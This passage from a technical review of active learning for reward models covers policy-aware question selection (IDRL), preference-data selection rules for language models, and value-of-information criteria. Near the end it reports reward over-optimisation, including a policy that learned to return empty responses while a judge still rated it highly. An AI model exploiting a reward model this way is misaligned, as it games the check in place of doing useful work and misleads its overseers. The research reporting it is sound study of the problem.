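3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about that difference.
4. Update the beliefs and repeat. When the questions run out, train the final policy on the average of the reward functions that remain plausible.

A more obvious criterion would be information about which policy is optimal. Lindner and colleagues reject it because it requires a probability for every possible policy, which is usually impossible to compute, and because it ignores how much the policies differ in return. Suppose a robot has two separate choices to make. In the first, either option is equally likely to be better, and the better one returns 0.1 more. In the second, one option has a 90% chance of being better, and the wrong choice lowers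 the return by 10. Resolving the first choice gives 1 bit of information about the optimal policy and raises the expected return by 0.05. Resolving the second gives only 0.469 bits but raises the expected return by 1.

IDRL avoids this mistake when beliefs are Gaussian, because large differences then have large variances, but not in general. In this example, each difference has only two possible values, and IDRL would also prioritise resolving the first choice, because entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the values are.

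The second step of the method also ignores the expected difference between policies, which is another weakness. Suppose one pair of policies is expected to differ by 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and another pair is expected to be equal, with a standard deviation of 1. IDRL selects the first pair, although its worse policy has only a 0.04% chance of turning out better. Knowing the exact difference would be worth less than 0.001 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. Thompson sampling usually prevents this, because a policy that is almost certainly worse rarely enters the candidate set, but it protects less well if the learner seldom refreshes the set.

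The method also assumes that the candidate set contains an optimal policy. If a third route in the food example led to the pear but was missing from the set, the robot would never ask about the pear. It could still take that route in the end, because its final policy isn't restricted to the candidates, but it would be relying on its initial guess about the pear.

### Simulated cars and robots

In all of Lindner and colleagues' experiments, a program answered the learner's questions using a true reward function hidden from the learner. In randomly generated grids, IDRL needed fewer questions than the other methods. One of those methods selected the questions that would change the current policy most, and it did worse because a large change in behaviour does not always bring a large improvement.

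In a driving simulator, the learner compared ways of driving on a highway with one other car. IDRL found better policies than the other methods, but they were only slightly better than those found by seeking information about the reward. The reward was a weighted sum of features of the drive, so most of what the learner could find out about it probably affected the driving.

The lead was much larger in a task the researchers designed themselves, in which a simulated robot has to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner asked for ratings of short clips from all over the corridor. The table gives the regret (the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward) after 20 ratings.

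| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions for their information about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. IDRL's first questions were about clips near the robot's starting point, and later ones were about places further along as the policy learned to reach them. With the swimming robot, IDRL produced much better policies than the other methods, although its reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. Overall accuracy was therefore a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness.

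The last three rows also show how much the method depends on its candidate policies. When these are chosen only once, at the start, they reflect the learner's initial beliefs, and regret is three to five times as high as with 20 updates. But updating is slow, and the full method took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the simpler methods.

For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and kept a small, fixed set of candidate policies. They tested this version on eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1,400 comparisons per run. Averaged over the tasks, IDRL learned good policies faster than methods that chose questions at random or by how much they would reveal about the reward. It was clearly better on some tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, but did worse than random questions on a few, including a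 running task called HalfCheetah. There were only five runs per task. IDRL could also draw questions from the behaviour of its candidate policies, which the other methods didn't have. Removing this advantage improved some results and worsened others, so some of the variation may come from which questions were available rather than how the learner chose among them.

### A policy for one environment or a reward for many

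A reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment may affect it in another. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice is building an agent that buys flights. She would pay \$5 to avoid a layover and \$3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the agent's reward function until it picks the best flight in a training set, a nonstop for \$7. Nothing in the agent's behaviour prompts her to think about overnight flights, so she forgets to penalise them, and the agent later buys an unsuitable flight from a different set.

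IDRL wouldn't have helped Alice, because once every plausible reward function favours the \$7 flight, the candidate set contains a single policy and there are no differences left to resolve. Mindermann and colleagues instead ask her to choose between two reward functions that would select the \$6 flight and the \$8 flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice reveals how much she minds flying overnight. They select such questions by expected information gain about the true reward function. In their simulations, this led to much lower regret in new environments than random questions.

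Information about the whole reward function is therefore more useful when nobody knows where the policy will operate. Lindner and colleagues say their method may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises, and suggest aiming for good policies across a distribution of environments.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developer specify which differences between reward functions matter. The developer supplies a function $f(R,R')$ that measures how similarly two reward functions behave, for example how often they agree about pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from the place where the robot will work. The learner then asks the question $Q$ that maximises

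$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{R,R'\mid Q,q}\big[f(R,R')\big]\Big],$$

where $q$ is the answer, and $R$ and $R'$ are two independent draws from the beliefs that would follow it. The aim is that the reward functions still plausible after the answer should behave alike, even if their parameters differ. If $f$ is minus the squared difference between the two functions' predictions of some quantity, the inner average is minus twice that quantity's variance, so the learner chooses the question that should leave the least variance in what the developer cares about.

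To evaluate the formula, Ellis and colleagues sample reward functions once from the current beliefs and weight each pair of functions by the probability that both give to the answer. They therefore don't need new samples for every possible question and answer. Unlike IDRL, the method doesn't need to find the best policy for each sampled reward function.

They tested three measures of similarity:

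- How probable each function makes the answers that the other would give to a set of comparisons.
- How similarly the two functions distribute probability over a set of trajectories, if better trajectories are more likely to be chosen.
- EPIC distance, a published measure that treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only in ways that can't change the optimal policy.

In each experiment, the learner asked its questions in one domain and its reward function was tested in another. In the first, the trajectories had 15 numerical features, and the distribution of ten of them changed between the domains. In the second, the learner asked about a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, and the reward function was for a different arm, the Jaco. In the third, the learner asked for comparisons between comments from a veterinary advice forum on Reddit, and had to learn a standard of writing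 quality that would also apply to a philosophy forum. In all three, the new criteria did better than choosing questions for information about the parameters.

In the first experiment, each criterion did best by its own measure of similarity. But on the Reddit data, the criterion based on answers ended up ahead even by the measure based on distributions. Ellis and colleagues suggest that greedy selection may be the reason.

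These results are less direct evidence about behaviour than Lindner and colleagues', because the researchers measured how similar the learned reward was to the true one and didn't train policies on it. The "true" views of writing quality were also randomly weighted sums of features such as reading difficulty and sentiment, not anyone's actual preferences. None of the three experiments included random questions, so we can't tell whether information about the parameters was a poor choice or only a less good one.

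### Comparing a trajectory with itself

Information about the parameters became the standard criterion partly because an earlier one had a worse fault. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing the question that removes the most "volume" from the set of possible reward functions. After an answer, each reward function's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that answer, and the volume removed is the total weight lost. They chose the question that removes the most weight when judged by whichever of the two answers removes less.

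The average probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so the answer that removes less weight can remove at most half of it. Comparing a trajectory with itself reaches this limit. Every reward function gives each answer a probability of one half, so every function loses half of its weight and their relative weights stay the same. The question gets the highest possible score but provides no information. An informative question can easily score lower. If two reward functions are equally likely, and one gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5, that answer removes only 0.3 of the weight.

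Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, note that volume removal therefore depends on its search stopping at a local optimum. They prove that expected information gain doesn't have this problem, because a comparison of a trajectory with itself scores zero, the lowest possible score. It scores zero for the same reason as candidate B in the earlier table of labels. Volume removal fails in the same way as choosing by predictive entropy.

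Their user study also suggests that information about the reward can improve behaviour. Ten people each assigned scores to eight mini-golf targets according to their own taste, then taught a robot to play. After 15 comparisons chosen by information gain, the robot predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, against 62% after 15 random ones. They rated its final shot 6.9 out of 9 on average, against 5.1 with random comparisons. The reward depended only on the speed and angle of the shot, and the robot could choose almost any combination, so little of what it learned could have been irrelevant to choosing a shot.

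### The evidence for learning the whole reward function

The most recent comparison appears to favour information about the parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, address how to estimate that information for neural networks. Their method, PreferenceEKF, restricts the network's parameters to a 200-dimensional subspace and uses an extended Kalman filter to update a Gaussian distribution over it after each answer. It can then draw 100 reward models with little computation, and it ran about five times as fast as training an ensemble of five networks.

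PreferenceEKF was compared with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per run. Of three criteria for choosing questions, information gain performed best overall, followed by disagreement, which selects the question where the sampled models' predictions vary most, and then predictive entropy. Information gain's advantage over random questions was less consistent. It was statistically significant for three of the five methods but not for PreferenceEKF ($p=0.077$), and one method did slightly worse with information gain than with random questions.

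This result doesn't contradict Lindner and colleagues, because Zhou and Biyik judged the criteria by how well the reward models predicted answers to 3,000 held-out comparisons. That measure depends on accuracy across all comparisons, including those that don't affect which policy is best. All three criteria are also based on uncertainty about the reward or the answer, not on which policies could be optimal.

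Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, and all five methods gave about equally good results, on par with training on the true reward or slightly worse. But they used D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour, and on many of its tasks a policy can do well with almost any reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced all the rewards in such datasets with a constant. On one version of the HalfCheetah task, the resulting policy scored 3,984, compared with 4,096 for the true reward. If the recorded behaviour is already good, the training algorithm can succeed largely by imitating it. On a medium-sized maze, where the recordings show trips to random destinations, using a constant reward lowered the score from 134.6 to 30.5.

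Zhou and Biyik's tasks included both mazes and robots of this kind, but their training algorithm was different, so their policies may have depended more on the reward than these figures suggest. Still, a tie in average performance across such tasks is weak evidence that the reward models were equally good.

Shin and colleagues also compared criteria by how well the resulting policies performed on five tasks where a constant reward did badly. The table gives the results for ensembles of reward models, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

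| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Disagreement did better than information gain on three of the five tasks, whereas Zhou and Biyik found the opposite order when they scored predictions. The paper claims that disagreement beat random questions on all five tasks, but its figures for merging traffic contradict this. With three runs per task, chance may explain much of the differences, especially in the kitchen task, where even the true reward led to a score of only 0.3 before rescaling.

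Shin and colleagues didn't include a criterion aimed at the policy either. To test IDRL's central claim with current methods, researchers would need to run both IDRL and a criterion based on information about the parameters, with the same reward model and pool of questions, then compare the resulting policies on tasks where the reward matters.

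## Choosing preference data for language models

Developers of language models also have to decide whether to collect data for the reward model or for the policy. They train on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Early attempts to select the most informative comparisons had little success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They fitted several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better. The researchers called disagreement a crude approximation and wrote that they would ideally choose pairs by expected value of information.

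Gleave and Irving (2022) tried the same approach with text in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, and it did no better than random selection. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. They suspected this was because they had fine-tuned every member from the same language model, which left the members too similar.

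### One dataset, two tests

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested separately how selection affects the reward model and the policy. Thirty open-weight language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule chose two of the 30 responses, and a large language model judged which was better. Some rules used predictions from 20 small reward models built on one frozen network, taking the average as the estimated quality of a response and the spread as the uncertainty of that estimate.

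The researchers fitted a new reward model to each finished dataset and measured how well the model recognised good responses on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Separately, they fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on each dataset and averaged its scores on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and open-ended questions.

For the fine-tuning they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If $y^+$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one, DPO minimises $-\log s(m)$, where $s$ is the logistic function and

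$$m=\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\lambda$ controls how close the policy stays to that model. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose there are five responses to a prompt.

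| Response | Predicted quality | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| D | 0.0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| E | −3.0 | −3.3 to −2.7 |

The main rules would choose as follows:

- InfoMax takes the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities. This is C and D, where the probability that C is better could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.97.
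- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random quality for each response from its range and takes the best, then draws again until it gets a different winner. It chooses A and B.
- MaxMinLCB looks for a response that is unlikely to lose to any other and pairs it with its closest rival. It also chooses A and B.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the best response from one random draw and the worst from another. It usually chooses A and E.
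- DeltaUCB takes the pair in which one response could have the highest probability of beating the other. It chooses A and E.

InfoMax is the closest of these to an information criterion. Like BALD, it ignores a pair if the reward models all agree that the two responses are equally likely to be preferred. Melikidze and colleagues introduce DRTS and DeltaUCB, and also test two rules that don't use the predictions. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. It needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's response is better.

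The table shows the improvement over the starting model on each test and the average gap between the judge's 1-to-5 scores for the two responses.

| Rule | Quality gap | Reward model | Fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| DTS | 0.3 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | +0.100 | +0.137 |
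| MaxMin | 3.3 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | +0.339 | +0.120 |

The researchers count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 for the reward model or 0.008 for the policy. InfoMax does about as well as random selection on the reward model but produces a significantly worse policy. DeltaQwen produces the worst reward model and the best policy. A developer who judged datasets by their reward models would therefore choose InfoMax's data over DeltaQwen's and get a much worse policy.

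InfoMax's result for the policy also held on three other sets of prompts, where the policy gained less than 40% as much as it did with random selection. Its reward models did slightly better than those trained on randomly selected data on two of these sets and worse on the third. DeltaQwen's lead is less secure because it depends on the open-ended questions, where scores varied far more than on the other benchmarks. Without those questions, DRTS gains 0.083 on average and DeltaQwen 0.077.

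The choice of judge led to a similar conflict. The reward model Skywork scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the judge the researchers used. But when they used Skywork's scores as labels in early experiments, the fine-tuned models got significantly worse.

### Why predictable comparisons helped the policy

In the example above, the reward models already give A a 99.8% chance of beating E, so the label can provide at most about 0.03 bits of information. The label for C and D could provide nearly 1 bit. DeltaQwen collects no labels, so an information criterion would score it zero. Yet the rules that choose predictable comparisons produced the best policies.

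Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the quality gaps. When one response is much better than the other, the policy gets a clear example of what to do and what to avoid, but the preference is more ambiguous when both are about equally good. DPO adds to the problem because $m$ is zero for every pair at the start of training, so each comparison has the same weight regardless of the gap. The policy may then learn incidental differences in wording from a comparison between two good responses.

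The results in the table fit this explanation fairly well. Every rule with an average gap of at least 1.6 improved the policy by more than 0.11, while no rule with a smaller gap improved it by more than 0.046. Good responses alone weren't enough, since DTS's preferred responses averaged 4.86 out of 5. When the researchers ran DRTS with only the 15 largest models, which left few bad responses to choose from, the policy's gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090.

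But gaps matter less with other training methods. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, random selection gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181, a difference of about one standard deviation across training runs. With another variant, IPO, DTS gained 0.128, about the same as random selection, despite its small gaps. InfoMax did badly with both variants, and with IPO its policy's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero.

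InfoMax's failure may not be entirely due to its criterion. The 20 small reward models share one frozen network, so their disagreement may predict their errors poorly, as Gleave and Irving found with their ensemble. InfoMax also chose unusually many responses from small, older models, whose quality was erratic. With a better estimate of uncertainty, it might choose different pairs.

The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB for the reward model is also doubtful. When the researchers repeated the process with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection's 0.278. The original scores may be higher partly because the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best benchmark score. If all 12 were equally good and each had a single run, the best score would exceed the average by about 1.6 standard deviations.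 This is 0.04 for DRTS, enough to explain its original score, but only 0.02 for DeltaUCB, too little to explain its score. With DRTS and DeltaUCB, the policies' gains over the five seeds averaged 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random selection.

The policy did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either new rule than with 60,000 chosen at random. This could save a lot of money, but the predictions came from a network that developers had already trained as a reward model, and the researchers don't count the comparisons used in that training. In a specialist field with no such model, selection might save less. No human labelled any of the data, so the experiments don't show how the rules would work with human judgements.

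### Random selection in online training

In the experiments above, 30 different models wrote the responses. In online training, the policy writes its own responses and learns from comparisons between them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether active selection helps in online training.

In each round, their active method works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
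2. The learner keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the policy's responses are least predictable.
3. From these prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The implicit reward of a response is $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the difference is the size of DPO's $m$.
4. A judge picks the better response in each pair, and the policy trains on the result.

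The baseline selects pairs at random. The researchers used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and data on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges were three versions of GPT-5 and three reward models, including a weak one called DeBERTa. The researchers measured how often the judge preferred each policy's responses to those of the starting model (the win rate), and how much the policy's average accuracy on standard benchmarks changed.

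Across 27 combinations of data, judge and model, with three runs for each method, active selection had the higher win rate in 10 and random selection in 17. When a version of GPT-5 was the judge, random selection had the higher win rate in all six comparisons. In one, it reached 85%, compared with 66% for active selection. A cycle of generation, selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time matters if a reward model provides the labels almost for free, but much less if each label requires an hour of a doctor's time.

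These results don't necessarily contradict those of Melikidze and colleagues, whose method also looks for large differences. A single policy's responses probably vary less in quality than those of 30 models, and DRTS gained little when it could choose only among strong models. DeltaUCB also measures differences with separate reward models, so it can select a contrast that the policy hasn't yet learned. Implicit reward comes from the policy itself, so a large difference means the policy has already changed to favour one of the responses.

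DPO weights a comparison by $1-s(m)$. The weight is 0.5 if the policy has no preference. If it has a strong preference, the weight is, for example, 0.018 when the judge agrees ($m=4$) and 0.982 when the judge disagrees ($m=-4$). Selecting pairs with large differences therefore helps most when the policy is often confidently wrong. Otherwise, many of the labels just confirm its existing preferences. The results of Oh and colleagues don't rule out active selection in general, because they tested only this one active method and no models above 7 billion parameters.

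The exception was a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters trained to be harmless. With random selection, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, but with active selection it hardly changed. The researchers suggest that active selection may prevent occasional collapses in fragile models. However, there were only three runs, and the 9.6-point average could come from one run that lost nearly 30 points and two that lost nothing.

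Active selection didn't always prevent collapse. On the instruction-following data, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. This is weak evidence that active selection made training safer.

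These experiments use two proxies. The selection criterion, based on entropy and implicit reward, is a proxy for how useful a label will be, and it did no better than chance. The judge's score is a proxy for the quality of the policy, and it sometimes rose while benchmark accuracy fell. In one harmlessness run, the Gemma model's responses became shorter until all 16 sampled were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. Better selection can't fix this if the judge keeps rewarding empty responses, which are harmless but not useful.

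### Evidence in favour of selection

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a learner should ask about pairs of responses that are nearly tied, which is almost the opposite of what DRTS and DeltaUCB do. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that predicts the preferred response in every pair. The D- and G-optimal designs are meant to reduce uncertainty about the reward, even when the preferred response is already clear.

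Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 2.0 for one pair, give or take 1.5, and 0.3 for another, give or take 0.8. The first pair is more uncertain, but its difference is almost certainly positive, so another label is unlikely to change the predicted preference. The second could go either way. Zhao and Jun score each pair by

$$D-|\hat\Delta|,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated difference and $D$ is the margin of error. This is how much the margin has to shrink before the preference is clear. The scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so their learner asks about the second pair.

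They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated comparisons, one with a small difference $\epsilon$ and the rest with a difference of 1. A learner based on G-optimality spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while their learner needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, these figures are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

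On a public dataset of human preferences, their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active methods, averaged over 50 runs. They also had each reward model choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two independent reward models scored the choices. The results favoured their method over all five alternatives, although some confidence intervals included zero.

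This is good evidence that selection can improve a reward model. It is consistent with the success of selecting for large gaps, because Zhao and Jun did not fine-tune a policy, and they call the effect of the reward model's accuracy on the final language model an open question. Their goal also counts every wrong preference equally, however small the difference between the two rewards, so asking mostly about near-ties can use many labels to prevent mistakes that matter little.

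Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward model only by whether it finds the best response, because it may still confuse the second and third best. Their concern is reasonable because a trained policy doesn't always give its best response, and the reward model's ranking of the others affects how often the policy gives each one. But confusing two responses of nearly equal quality does little harm.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. They sample several responses to each prompt and use an existing reward model to estimate the probability that each response beats each of the others. A prompt's preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half. It is low for a prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?", where responses are similar, and high when some responses are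 much better than others.

They prove that the size of DPO's update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. For example, suppose half the responses to a prompt are good and half are bad. If the rewards for good and bad responses differ by 4, the variance is about 0.116. If they differ by 0.5, it is about 0.0075, and the limit on the update is about 2.5 times lower. Like the ceiling on the value of information, this limit is more useful for discarding prompts than for ranking the rest, especially since a large update isn't necessarily an improvement.

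In the paper's experiments, prompts with high preference variance led to better policies than random prompts. On the UltraFeedback dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the whole dataset. The paper describes the labels in that experiment as human annotations, but a language model produced UltraFeedback's labels. The results agree with Melikidze and colleagues' finding that DPO learns more from strong contrasts. Both methods rely on an existing reward model to find the contrasts.

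### When the policy exploits the reward model

Instead of using DPO, many developers train the policy to maximise a reward model's score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the policy may then drift too far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The usual precaution is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

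where $r$ is the learned reward and $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward model.

Researchers call this problem reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and fitted smaller reward models to its labels. As they optimised policies against a smaller model, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they optimised by generating $n$ responses and keeping the one that scored highest, the gold score followed

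$$d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

which reaches its maximum at $d=a/2b$. Larger reward models and more labels generally led to higher gold scores. They varied how many labels the reward model had, but not how they selected them.

The later results of Oh and colleagues show that over-optimisation can also occur when the policy trains with DPO on a judge's labels. Even when the judge was Skywork, a much stronger reward model, two of the three models trained on the instruction data lost more than 9 points of accuracy with either selection method.

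Selection could make over-optimisation worse by leaving gaps in the reward model's data. Suppose the true reward depends only on quality, but in every selected pair the better response is one unit higher in quality and one unit longer. We then can't tell from the labels whether people prefer quality or length. A reward model that gives each a weight of one half predicts every selected comparison correctly. If a policy adds ten units of length and loses one unit of quality, the learned reward rises by 4.5 while the true reward falls by 1. Comparing responses of equal quality and different lengths would have revealed the mistake. The straight-line design that measures only at the endpoints has the same problem, because the model fits the selected data perfectly even when it is wrong.

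None of the language-model studies above tests whether this happens. Melikidze and colleagues name over-optimisation as a risk, but they never trained a policy against a reward model fitted to selected data. They used DPO, as did Guo and colleagues. Oh and colleagues used fixed judges, so selection affected only what the policy learned from them. Zhao and Jun came closest by having a reward model choose the best of eight responses, but this is mild optimisation. It moves the policy only about 1.2 nats from its starting point, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Lindner and colleagues did train policies on rewards learned from selected questions, but in simulated control tasks.

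A reward model fitted to DeltaQwen's data was far less accurate than one fitted to random pairs, possibly because every DeltaQwen comparison involves the same two models. DPO still produced a good policy from these data, but a policy trained to maximise that reward model's score might do much worse. Researchers could test this with the method of Gao and colleagues. They would fit one reward model to selected labels and another to the same number of random labels, then compare how far they can optimise against each before the gold score falls.

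Selection could also reduce over-optimisation. A policy is most likely to exploit the reward model on responses unlike those in its training data, and a learner that requests labels for responses where the reward model is uncertain could correct it there. This requires the reward model to be uncertain where it is wrong, but in Gleave and Irving's ensemble, uncertainty was only weakly related to error.

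## Deriving the criterion from the downstream loss

EPIG suits a learner that predicts labels under log loss, and IDRL suits one that has to choose between policies. A developer with some other goal can derive a criterion for it by calculating the value of information with her own loss function:

1. List the actions available once the data are in, such as the treatments a doctor could give.
2. Write down the loss $\ell(z,a)$ of each action $a$ in each possible state $z$.
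3. For every possible result of a candidate observation, update the beliefs and find the action with the lowest expected loss.
4. Average these lowest losses over the results, according to how probable each result is.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest average.

Suppose a town is planning a flood wall. The next big flood will reach 1, 2 or 3 metres, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Walls of those heights cost \$1 million, \$2 million and \$5 million, and each holds back any flood up to its height. A flood that tops the wall costs \$20 million. The town can pay for one survey before it builds.

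| What the survey reveals | Information (bits) | Expected loss (\$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.0 |
| Whether the flood will exceed 1 metre | 1.000 | 3.0 |
| Whether it will exceed 2 metres | 0.722 | 2.6 |

With no survey, the town's best choice is the 3-metre wall. After the more informative survey, it still builds that wall half the time. The less informative survey saves more money because it lets the town build the 2-metre wall 80% of the time.

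This calculation is easy with three states and three actions, but it grows quickly. With 1,000 candidates, 100 imagined results for each, 1,000 sampled states and 50 actions, choosing one observation takes 5 billion evaluations of the loss and 100,000 updates of the model. If the action is a continuous number or a whole probability distribution, the third step requires solving an optimisation problem for every imagined result. The practical methods all avoid some part of this work.

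### Criteria that already follow from the recipe

Hu and Mussmann apply the recipe to a classifier that will receive one more label and then report class probabilities for a set of target inputs. Under log loss, this gives EPIG, up to a constant factor. Roy and McCallum's expected error reduction and MacKay's 1992 predictive criterion also become the same criterion under log loss.

They also derive BAIT, a method that Ash and colleagues published in 2021, using approximations they describe as informal:

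1. When the classifier has many labels, its fitted parameters are close to the best ones. Its excess loss on the target inputs is then roughly quadratic in the remaining error, with a curvature matrix $F$.
2. The covariance of that error is roughly the inverse of $F_S$, the curvature of the loss on the labelled data once the new batch $S$ has joined them.
3. The expected excess loss is therefore roughly proportional to the trace of $F_S^{-1}F$, and BAIT chooses the batch that minimises it.

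In logistic regression, neither matrix depends on the new labels, so BAIT can compute both without hypothetical labels. In linear regression, the trace is the average prediction variance over the target inputs, which is the I criterion from experimental design.

The table shows the final task for which each criterion is the right one-step choice.

| Criterion | What the learner must do at the end | Loss |
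|---|---|---|
| BALD | Report a distribution over the parameters | Log loss |
| EPIG | Report probabilities for target labels | Log loss |
| Expected variance reduction | Give a number for each target input | Squared error |
| BAIT | Report probabilities for target labels, after many labels | Log loss, approximately |

The derivations all assume that the learner will stop after the next label or batch, so they don't remove the faults of greedy selection.

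### Retraining on imagined labels

Roy and McCallum (2001) followed the recipe almost literally for classifiers. As Huang and colleagues describe the method, the learner takes a candidate, assumes one of its possible labels, retrains the model and calculates the loss it now expects on the rest of the pool. It repeats this for every label, averages the losses weighted by the current model's label probabilities, and chooses the candidate with the lowest average.

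The method works in principle with any classification loss. But at one second per retraining, choosing one example to label from a pool of 100,000 with two classes would take more than two days. Roy and McCallum therefore used models that can be updated quickly with a new example, along with further approximations. Another weakness is that the retrained model estimates its own future loss. If an imagined label makes the model overconfident, its estimated loss falls even though its predictions may have become worse.

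Expected variance reduction, which Cohn introduced in 1993, is much cheaper for some regression models. The criterion is the average fall in the variance of the predictions on target inputs. For a Gaussian process $f$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, it has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{EVR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)}\left[\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(f(x_*),f(x)\big)^2}{\mathrm{var}\big(f(x)\big)+\sigma^2}\right].$$

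The learner needs only the model's current covariances and a sample of target inputs. It doesn't need to consider possible labels, because in this model the variance after an observation doesn't depend on the observed value. In the earlier Gaussian process, where the function and the noise both have variance 1, a label at the target input lowers the variance there by 0.5. A label 1 unit away lowers it by 0.068, and a label 2 units away lowers it by 0.0002.

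Like the I criterion, this formula is right only if the loss is squared error and the model is correct.

### Learning only enough to act

Many decisions don't require an accurate prediction. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani et al., 2014) assigns each action a decision region, the set of hypotheses under which that action is acceptable. The learner can stop once all the remaining hypotheses lie within one region, even if it can't tell them apart.

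Regions can overlap, which makes the problem harder than the one EC2 solves. Suppose a patient has illness A, B or C. One drug treats A and B, another treats B and C, and a third treats A and C. A method that drew edges only between illnesses with no drug in common would draw none and stop immediately, even though no drug treats all three. Javdani and colleagues instead connect larger groups of hypotheses that have no acceptable action in common, and choose tests that break up these groups. They proved that their method is competitive with the best possible policy.

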